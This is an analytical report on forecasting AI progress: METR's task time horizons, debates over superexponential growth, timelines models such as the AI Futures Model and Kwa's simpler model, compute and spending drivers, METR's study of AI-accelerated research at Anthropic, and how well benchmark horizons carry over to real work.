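*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also fits trends to the models before Opus 4.5. Their human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, and a hyperbola fitted them far better than an exponential. For METR's 50% horizons, the exponential fitted slightly better. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and its result was sensitive to which models it included. If the hyperbolic trend held, AI would overtake METR's baseliners at every task length in September 2026, and stronger baselines would delay this only until December 2026 or April 2027.

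Overtaking these baseliners is much easier than automating a software team. On the fitted curves, Opus 4.5 had already overtaken them at every practical task length, but the post doesn't claim that Claude codes as well as a properly motivated engineer. An infinite human-relative horizon is therefore weak evidence about when AI will automate coding.

### Do longer tasks need fewer new skills?

Lifland's other argument is that the horizon's growth would become superexponential well before the horizon became infinite. He divides the skills a task requires into specialised knowledge and "long-horizon agency", which includes making and revising plans, breaking a project into parts, sensing which directions are promising, and noticing mistakes. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better long-horizon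 agency. People reuse the same planning skills throughout a long project, so he expects an improvement in those skills to help with many long tasks at once. Each doubling would then need less progress than the one before.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, doubts this because AI models learn from examples, and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. An amateur might complete a week-long job by following tutorials, but a year-long job requires years of experience. Long projects could therefore require new skills for which AI developers have little training data. METR's data can't show whether they do, because its longest well-measured tasks take about a day.

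Lifland's intuition is that growth will become substantially superexponential at horizons between weeks and months. He also estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied for the model. These estimates suggested that the model's formula speeds up growth too much at short horizons relative to long ones.

Neither argument determines when growth becomes superexponential or how sharply it accelerates. The horizon could grow exponentially until just before the decisive system arrives and then jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's authors, replies that a forecaster who doesn't know when the jump will come should give it a probability that rises smoothly over time. This is a reason to allow for an infinite horizon, but the forecaster still has to choose how quickly the probability rises.

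The recent speed-up doesn't help much with that choice. In December 2025 even Kokotajlo leaned against reading it as the start of a superexponential curve, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including some for which the theory predicts no superexponential growth.

A reader of the model made the more basic objection that both arguments are about how ability translates into hours of human work, and neither gives a reason for ability to grow faster. Even if the last few skills take the horizon from one year to infinity, AI systems won't gain those skills any sooner. One of the model's authors replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that a system can automate coding, so a forecaster can use a horizon length as the requirement for automation. But this works only if the forecaster knows how long the horizon must be.

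### From effective compute to an automated coder

The AI Futures Model gets from these ideas to a date in five steps:

1. Project effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. This depends on the future supply of chips and researchers, and on how much AI speeds up research.
2. Convert effective compute into an 80% time horizon. The next doubling of the horizon takes a certain number of tenfold increases in effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before.
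3. Choose the horizon required for an Automated Coder, a system that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company.
4. Find the date when effective compute is high enough for that horizon.
5. Repeat the calculation with many combinations of settings to get a range of dates.

Once the Automated Coder arrives, the horizon no longer affects the results. The later stages depend mainly on how good AI systems become at choosing and interpreting experiments ("research taste" in the model). They end with superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

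Because d applies to effective compute, not time, d = 1 doesn't guarantee exponential growth over time. The horizon's growth would still speed up if AI accelerated research, and would slow down if companies ran short of chips.

The table shows how d interacts with the required horizon. The starting horizon is assumed to be 30 minutes, and one unit is the increase in the logarithm of effective compute needed for the next doubling.

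| Required 80% horizon | d = 1 | d = 0.92 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 8.4 units | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| One working year | 12.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
| 125 working years | 18.9 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Infinite | never | 12.5 | 6.7 |

The lower d is, the less it matters how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs. At d = 1, reaching a 125-year horizon takes more than twice as much growth as reaching a one-month horizon, but at d = 0.85 it takes less than 30% more. This helps forecasters, because nobody knows the required horizon. Kokotajlo asks whether one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years.

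The date is very sensitive to d. The model's median value is 0.92, which the group chose partly because a value such as 0.7 fitted past horizons badly. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moves the forecast from December 2027 to November 2034. The range of 2028 to 2050 for the first Automated Coder in Kwa's note for METR comes from varying d, and Kwa objects that there is little data on this parameter.

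Using his own settings, Kokotajlo found that purely exponential growth would delay the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. When he also replaced the long-run trend with the recent doubling time of about four months, it arrived in 2030. An early date therefore doesn't require superexponential growth if the recent pace continues. He wasn't sure he should leave the other settings unchanged, because someone who expects exponential growth may interpret a long horizon differently and so choose a different requirement for the Automated Coder.

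### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The group published its first timelines model in April 2025, alongside *AI 2027*. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's 80% horizons, with a 45% weight on superexponential growth in which each doubling was 10% easier than the last.

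In a June 2025 critique, titotal objected in part that the superexponential curve becomes infinite on the same date whatever the starting horizon. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a d of 0.9, that takes 45 months (before any speed-up from AI research), whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The forecasters replied that a system with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. This answers the nanosecond example, but once a forecaster has settled on today's doubling time and d, today's horizon still has no effect on when the curve becomes infinite.

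titotal also ran the model backwards and found a bug in how it calculated the effect of AI on the speed of research. The model assumed a speed-up of 1.1 times in 2025 and 8.5 times at the superhuman coder. It interpolated between these two numbers on a logarithmic scale, which gave 3.06 at the halfway point. Running it backwards gave values below 1 for earlier years, as if AI tools had made research slower than having no AI at all. The authors had meant to interpolate only the part of the speed-up above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 at the halfway point.

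Fixing this bug alone delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by nine months. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that all the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

The curve in a well-known graph of the forecast didn't come from the timelines model, as titotal pointed out. The forecasters later found an error in the curve as well. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to be 15% easier than the last, but the curve applied this to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. They apologized, but noted that the correct curve predicted slower growth in 2025, which would have made METR's new results look more favourable to their forecast.

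titotal also showed, before Moss did, that very different curves fit the same past horizons. The authors agreed but still defended superexponential growth, and decided that their original 45% weight had been too low. After the bug fix, the superexponential curve matched past horizons much better, but they put this down largely to luck, because they hadn't tested it before publication.

The group's updated model of mid-2025 gave superexponential growth a probability of about 90%, but often delayed its start until the horizon reached a randomly chosen length. titotal saw no justification for the delay. The recent speed-up in METR's data can't support a delayed start, because growth in these simulations is still exponential at the time of the speed-up. The skills argument gives some reason to expect growth to become superexponential later, but not to expect the change to be sudden.

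titotal has commented only briefly on the December 2025 model, asking for evidence that it matches real data. METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year, titotal wrote, while the superexponential forecast from *AI 2027* had not. That comparison is weaker now, because Claude Opus 4.6 and later models have exceeded METR's long-run trend.

### A timelines model without time horizons

Kwa's response to the sensitivity of the AI Futures Model was to build one that doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters instead of 33. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes it as one researcher's simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It forecasts f, the share of AI research and development tasks that AI has automated, using three equations:

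S′ = R · S^(1−β)

R = (L/(1−f))^α · C^ζ

f = σ(v · (log(C·S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, S′ is how fast it grows, and β is how quickly further gains become harder to find. R is research output, which depends on human labour L and computing power C, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. People work only on the tasks that AI hasn't automated, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100.

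C·S is effective compute, and E is the amount at which AI automates half the tasks. The logistic function σ keeps the automated share between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

A rough calculation shows where the forecast comes from. Kwa assumes that in early 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold, and that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of tasks. Starting from the middle of that range, with a middling value for v, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, it would reach that level in autumn 2031. In the full model, automation speeds up research, but further software gains get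 harder and computing power grows more slowly after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

Kwa's forecast of near-complete automation in the early 2030s doesn't depend on an infinite horizon or superexponential growth in capability. Kwa deliberately ruled out both and also assumed that AI never automates all of the work. This milestone differs slightly from the Automated Coder because Kwa's tasks include research decisions as well as coding.

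The model still requires a conversion from effective compute to the share of work automated, which nobody has measured well. Slower automation (a lower v) and a higher β delay the date more than any other change. Kwa would get a date after 2036 only if both values were unfavourable. He argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it down. One commenter thought the model assigned an implausibly high probability to 99% automation before 2040.

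Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, and its parameters are educated guesses. He would like to test it on data from before 2026 but doubts this is feasible, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

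## What drives the trend: computing power, algorithms and AI doing research

Time horizons grew because developers trained models with more computing power, found better algorithms and, more recently, used AI systems in their own research. Anyone who extends the trend assumes these inputs will keep growing as they have, but can't tell from the curve when one of them is about to slow.

### From inputs to a doubling time

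Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that each doubling of effective compute makes the horizon about 37% longer. Becker works at METR. Over one year, this gives:

doublings of the horizon = 0.454 × (doublings of training compute + doublings from better algorithms)

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and better algorithms multiply its effect by 3.5, which is 1.8 doublings. The horizon then doubles 1.7 times a year, or every 6.9 months. This matches METR's long-run trend, but Whitfill and colleagues derived the figure of 3.5 from that trend, so the match isn't independent evidence. Still, the equation lets us change one input at a time. The last column of the table shows how long the horizon would take to grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours.

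| Case | Growth of compute per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Doubling time | 40 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth continues | 4× | 3.5× | 6.9 months | 39 months |
| Compute growth halves | 2× | 3.5× | 9.4 months | 53 months |
| Compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve | 2× | 1.9× | 13.9 months | 78 months |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 4× | 12× | 4.7 months | 27 months |

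Compute accounts for about half of the growth in the time horizon, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress shortens the horizon's doubling time by only a third. For the horizon to grow twice as fast with no change in the growth of compute, algorithms would have to improve about three times as fast.

### How slower compute growth would delay the milestones

Whitfill and colleagues assume that if compute growth halves, algorithmic progress halves too, because researchers need computing power to try out their ideas. In their model, the pace of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, but not on the amount of research labour, whether human or AI. If compute for experiments also grows in proportion to compute for training, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of total compute.

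They checked part of this model on two families of openly available language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for the larger models having relatively little training data. Most of these horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

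The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The 50% time horizon then reaches one month in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. For the 80% time horizon, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon is further from one month when the slowdown begins, so more of its growth happens at the slower pace. Milestones that models reach before 2028 aren't delayed.

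Relaxing two of the assumptions changes these results. If researchers' labour also contributes to algorithmic progress, and staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Allowing for the flattening at the top of the line has a much larger effect, increasing the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

However, GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a work-week horizon in September 2026, about a year and a half before the seven-month trend would have reached it even without a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 happened without faster growth in compute costs, and concludes that capabilities depend on compute less than people had believed. This is evidence against strict proportionality between compute growth and horizon growth. A compute slowdown would still lengthen the doubling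 time, because compute is still an input, but from about four months rather than seven.

### Money, chips, power and pauses

US spending on compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI, growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, annual spending would exceed $18 trillion in 2030, more than half of what the US economy currently produces in a year. Spending growth must therefore slow before then. Compute would then lose its largest source of growth, though it would still grow for a while because newer chips do more calculations per dollar.

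Shortages of chips and electricity can limit the growth of computing power before a shortage of money does. Chip factories, data centres and power connections take years to build, and larger projects generally take longer, so a company can't turn a sudden increase in revenue into computing power straight away. These lead times also make growth somewhat predictable a year ahead, because much of the hardware for the next year's models is already on order.

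Developers may also slow down on purpose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for all frontier developers to improve their models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. No fitted trend includes such a decision, and its effect depends on what the companies stop. If they stopped both training and research for three months, every later milestone would be delayed by three months. If they stopped only releases, METR's public chart would flatten and then jump when releases resumed, because the unreleased models would have kept improving. A pause by one company would matter less, because the trend follows the best model from any company.

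### Did reinforcement learning cause a temporary speed-up?

Hilton expects the boost from reinforcement learning to fade because its share of training compute can't keep rising. Suppose a developer spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute grows fourfold a year. If it also raises reinforcement learning's share tenfold each year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 40-fold a year. After two years the share reaches 100%, and growth drops back to fourfold a year.

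*METR Time Horizons* uses the same reasoning to forecast a slowdown in 2026 and a return in 2027 to doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the seven-month pace. AI agents would reach later milestones two years earlier, but the long-run pace would not change.

Ord has a different explanation that also predicts a slowdown. He argues that developers achieved much of the recent growth by letting models use more computing power on each task, and that the hourly cost of running the best models is rising exponentially. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes his cost estimates. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of what it would cost to pay a person to do it, horizons still doubled about every three months, so higher spending per task can't account for most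 of the growth.

The 2026 data don't show the expected slowdown so far. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025, and a seven-month doubling time would have raised that to about 12 hours by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon was about 40 hours, which is three doublings in a little over nine months. Both measurements are uncertain, but if growth had already been slowing, the horizon should have been below 12 hours.

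The 80% horizons give a similar picture. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd predicted from Anthropic's benchmark scores that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of around six hours. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that it has four hours on METR's chart. That is less than Todd predicted but well above the little over an hour for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released a few months before METR added Mythos to its chart.

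The forecast that the doubling time will return to seven months in 2027 has not yet been resolved. A steady doubling time also doesn't prove that the same cause is still driving the trend. For example, gains from reinforcement learning could have faded in 2026 just as AI systems began to speed up research, without changing the trend in time horizons.

### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code volume, and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a small number of requests.

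METR's main measurement was a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

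METR's estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside the company can test. The technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three such models finished training between July and October.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, though it stressed how uncertain that number was. Other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez wrote in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it had lasted. People still directed the research, and AI mostly assisted them.

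Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". METR's own researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Readers therefore have to take the 80% judgment largely on trust, unlike the 1.9, which is a measurement with a published interval.

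The index could overstate the speed-up because it concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, in which case an average since October 2025 would understate the current pace.

### Has Anthropic doubled its pace because of AI?

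Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In September, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi. A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though this was not a finding of the study.

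These statements differ less than they appear to. On METR's central figures, the pace was 1.9 times the old one, and AI accounted for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72. AI alone had therefore raised the pace about 1.7-fold, somewhat short of a doubling. The uncertainty is easily wide enough for the true value to be above or below the threshold.

Doubling researchers' output doesn't double the pace of progress, because experiments still need compute and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Evidence about individual researchers therefore can't show how much AI is speeding up progress overall. Kwa (2026) calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, based on the company's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and concise as the old, and others at METR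 disagreed with his conclusion.

Staff surveys give even larger numbers. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Randomized trials would give better evidence, but METR found its own trial method had become unreliable, partly because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up.

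### Spending and catching up

A company's models can also improve faster because the company is catching up with the frontier, and Naam argues that this explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. One company can double its pace this way without changing the pace of the best models overall, so the horizon trend may not speed up. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, the public index's steady rise of 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months. However, the public index leaves out unreleased models, which raised METR's estimate for Anthropic.

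According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. After METR's report, other sceptics similarly noted that Anthropic's spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't fully answer them, because spending on experiments, staff and AI agents can speed up while spending on training grows at its old rate. METR (2026) had warned in July that measuring AI's contribution to progress also requires estimating the contributions of other inputs.

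Higher spending and AI doing research partly overlap as explanations of the trend. A company that runs ten times as many AI agents gets more research done even if the agents are no better than before, and that extra work counts under both explanations. A forecaster needs to separate gains from running more agents, which stop growing when the budget does, from gains from better agents, which can continue.

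### When would the feedback sustain itself?

AI can speed up research without setting off growth that feeds on itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. A loop's strength is the product of its elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%.

In a simple feedback loop, better AI produces more research and more research produces better AI. If a 10% improvement in AI leads to 4% more research output, and that improves AI by a further 2%, the loop has a strength of 0.2, because each gain is 0.2 times the one before. The next round adds 0.4%, the one after that 0.08%, and the total settles at 12.5%, a quarter more than the original gain. At a strength of 1, each round would add as much as the one before, and above 1 the rounds would keep getting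 larger.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded from a rough calculation in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they appeared to be getting stronger. Cunningham works at METR, which was still studying Anthropic when the paper came out. The two results are compatible, because a loop below the threshold still speeds up progress while spending and compute keep growing, and speeds it up more as the loop strengthens. But this extra growth depends on spending and compute, and would shrink if they shrank.

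The paper also distinguishes narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems could get much better at the benchmarks and well-specified problems of AI research without improving as much at other economically valuable work. Such narrow gains alone could make METR's horizons and Anthropic's index accelerate, since both favour well-specified tasks.

Naam is more sceptical about the size of the effect. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One reason for a weak loop is that some parts of research are hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for access to an undigitised collection of scientific papers. As AI takes over the other tasks, the ones people still do limit the pace of research.

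METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it had little confidence in this conclusion. If it is right, the feedback loop in which AI helps develop better AI could keep strengthening for at least another year.

### What each account implies for the next year

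None of these accounts includes a published horizon for September 2027, but each implies a doubling time. The table uses these doubling times to project forward from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in September 2026, taking the current doubling time as 3.6 months.

| Account | Doubling time over the year | 50% horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The horizon follows compute at the historical ratio (Whitfill and colleagues) | 7 months, or longer if compute slows | 130 hours or less |
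| The boost from reinforcement learning ends (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3.6 months until January, then 7 months | about 190 hours |
| Spending and other inputs drive the speed-up (Imas and Garicano) | 3.6 months while they keep growing as fast | about 400 hours |
| Research feedback helps but can't sustain itself (Cunningham and colleagues) | 3.6 months or slightly less | 400 hours or somewhat more |
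| Research feedback keeps strengthening (the risk METR describes) | starts at 3.6 months, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | about 580 hours |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, a gap of just over two doublings. An error of a factor of two in one model's horizon could hide much of that gap, so a forecaster would need several new models to tell a fading trend from a strengthening one. Even then, the forecaster couldn't use horizons to tell whether spending or moderate research feedback was driving growth, because both imply about 400 hours. A slowdown in spending would be more informative. If horizons still doubled every three or four months, there would be a much stronger case that AI research was the main cause.

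## Whether longer benchmark horizons carry over to real work

The tasks in METR's suite are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. Much paid work is none of these, so a model's horizon is probably longer on the suite than on real work. A forecaster needs to know how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

Suppose the benchmark horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon on real work is 32 times shorter, or 75 minutes. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so if both horizons grow at the same pace, the real-work horizon reaches each milestone 20 months after the benchmark horizon does. For example, the benchmark horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) after about eight months, and the real-work horizon after about 28. If the real-work horizon grows more slowly, the delay gets longer with each milestone.

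| Doubling time on real work | Months until the real-work horizon is 167 hours | Gap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 | 32-fold |
| 6 months | 42 | 128-fold |
| 12 months | 85 | 512-fold |

Most criticism of METR's chart is about the size of the gap. The evidence on growth is thinner and matters more for distant milestones.

### Computer use and freelance jobs

In a follow-up to the original study, METR applied the same method to other kinds of task. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons on visual computer tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter. In a January note for METR, Kwa gives models' poor perception as one reason, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes.

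If horizons on computer-use tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks, they are 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. If they double every seven months, they reach a given length three to four years after software horizons do. This lag affects many jobs that involve some computer use but are mainly about other work. For example, an agent that can write a program but can't click through it to check that the buttons work will fail a job that requires both.

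OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. Price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes an engineer, so models should fail more often on expensive jobs, and Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why they don't. Price may be a poor measure of hours, since a client might pay extra for an urgent fix. But if it is a good measure, length does not make these jobs harder for models, and a time horizon can't describe their ability, because a model that completes 40% of jobs at every length has no length at which its success rate is 50%.

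### Messy tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed five ways in which their tasks differ from real ones, which Witkin quotes against them:

- A program can score every task.
- No task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake.
- The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

METR also broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and scored every task that takes people a minute or longer on them. No model it tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result, because METR itself says that messier tasks are more like real work.

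The 30% figure describes how well models up to early 2025 performed. Kwa and colleagues also compared how success on the two halves changed over time. It rose at a similar pace on both, and they saw no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This is evidence that the gap stays roughly constant, though the tasks cover a narrow range of messiness, since even the messiest are scored by a program and involve no consulting with colleagues.

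Kwa's note gives a reason the gap might grow. Developers can do reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score, and they train their models extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating performance at work, METR would need scorable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' training tasks, and Kwa thinks these are hard to write. As developers spend more on this training, models could improve faster on METR's kind of task than on work that no program can score.

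A task's length seems to be less of an obstacle when the instructions are clear. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* cites agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, or ported a very large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. Of the 19 software tasks in METR's own suite with estimated lengths above eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

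### The people METR timed

Witkin considers the human completion times a more serious flaw than the tasks. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional network. For HCAST, 140 people attempted about four tasks each, giving METR around three successful times per task. Witkin objects that nobody can generalize from so few people, recruited this way, to software engineers as a whole.

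This is a fair objection to estimates of how long the horizon is. It matters less for estimates of how fast the horizon grows, because the doubling time would change little if the group were uniformly slow or if individuals differed by chance.

Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. METR also paid bonuses that countered this incentive. Anyone who completed a task got a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person also got their full rate multiplied by that average. At $80 an hour and an average of four hours, the bonus for the fastest time was $320, while an extra hour of work earned $80. People close to the fastest time had good reason to hurry, but those with no chance of it could still earn more by taking longer.

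Witkin's point about leaked answers matters more for growth. About 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions, which AI models have probably seen in training. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 task families in METR's suite to METR's ratings of this risk. Eleven of those 35 families contained tasks with public solutions, and another ten contained tasks that were public without their solutions. If newer models have memorized more of the answers, METR's chart exaggerates their progress. Witkin's count shows that the risk exists, but it doesn't measure how much any model benefited from leaked answers.

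### Tasks that call for judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included some AI research tasks in which success is a matter of judgment. One asked models to design an evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Yet Newsroom America reports that METR rates the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago. Both can be true if a design could clear METR's bar without being useful.

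Models did worse than people on the other task, which was to score philosophical arguments. METR may have taken this task from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) had used in September to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release.

Neither result can be placed on the horizon chart, because a grade such as "borderline above the bar" doesn't correspond to a task length in hours. For the same reason, a year of improvement can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

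OpenAI researchers say that agents lack "research taste" and often produce low-quality work that needs close review, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Judgment matters more in longer projects. An agent that fixes a bug rarely has to decide what is worth doing, but a month of research involves many such decisions, and one bad early choice can waste the rest of the month. A month-long horizon on tasks with clear goals would therefore mean only that an agent can carry out a month of research that a person has already planned.

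### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Naam bases his argument on data from the companies that build the models. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. From ECI scores, he infers that METR's chart would put the 80% horizons of the same companies' models at roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times as long. By his count, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

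The comparison depends on how the companies defined a task and a success. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI agent read records of its researchers' sessions and judge whether each task succeeded. The sample was a random 2% of conversations between January and July, according to a reply in the LessWrong discussion of the post. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Tasks could count as successes even when people stepped in, as they did at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

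OpenAI's November report uses a revised method and covers more months. Its headline figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own. Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but it covers a single period, so it doesn't show growth.

Several differences between these data and METR's suite could account for much of the gap.

METR's task lengths come from contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experienced researchers, dividing by that ratio would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to between two-fold and seven-fold. But OpenAI describes its measure only as the time "a human" would take, and if that means an ordinary engineer, no correction is needed. Naam puts the difference in speed at up to tenfold, and a tenfold correction would leave a gap of about threefold.

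METR checks that its tasks can be done, but in real work a researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for these cases. The correction is uncertain, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

Researchers don't give agents a random sample of their work. If they keep back the tasks they expect an agent to fail, OpenAI's success rates overstate how often agents would succeed at research in general, and the true gap is larger than Naam's estimate.

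The nine-hour and six-hour horizons are inferred rather than measured. Claude Mythos Preview's measured horizon of four hours is only 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though newer models would presumably have longer horizons.

Success also varies widely by type of work, so no single horizon describes all of it. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

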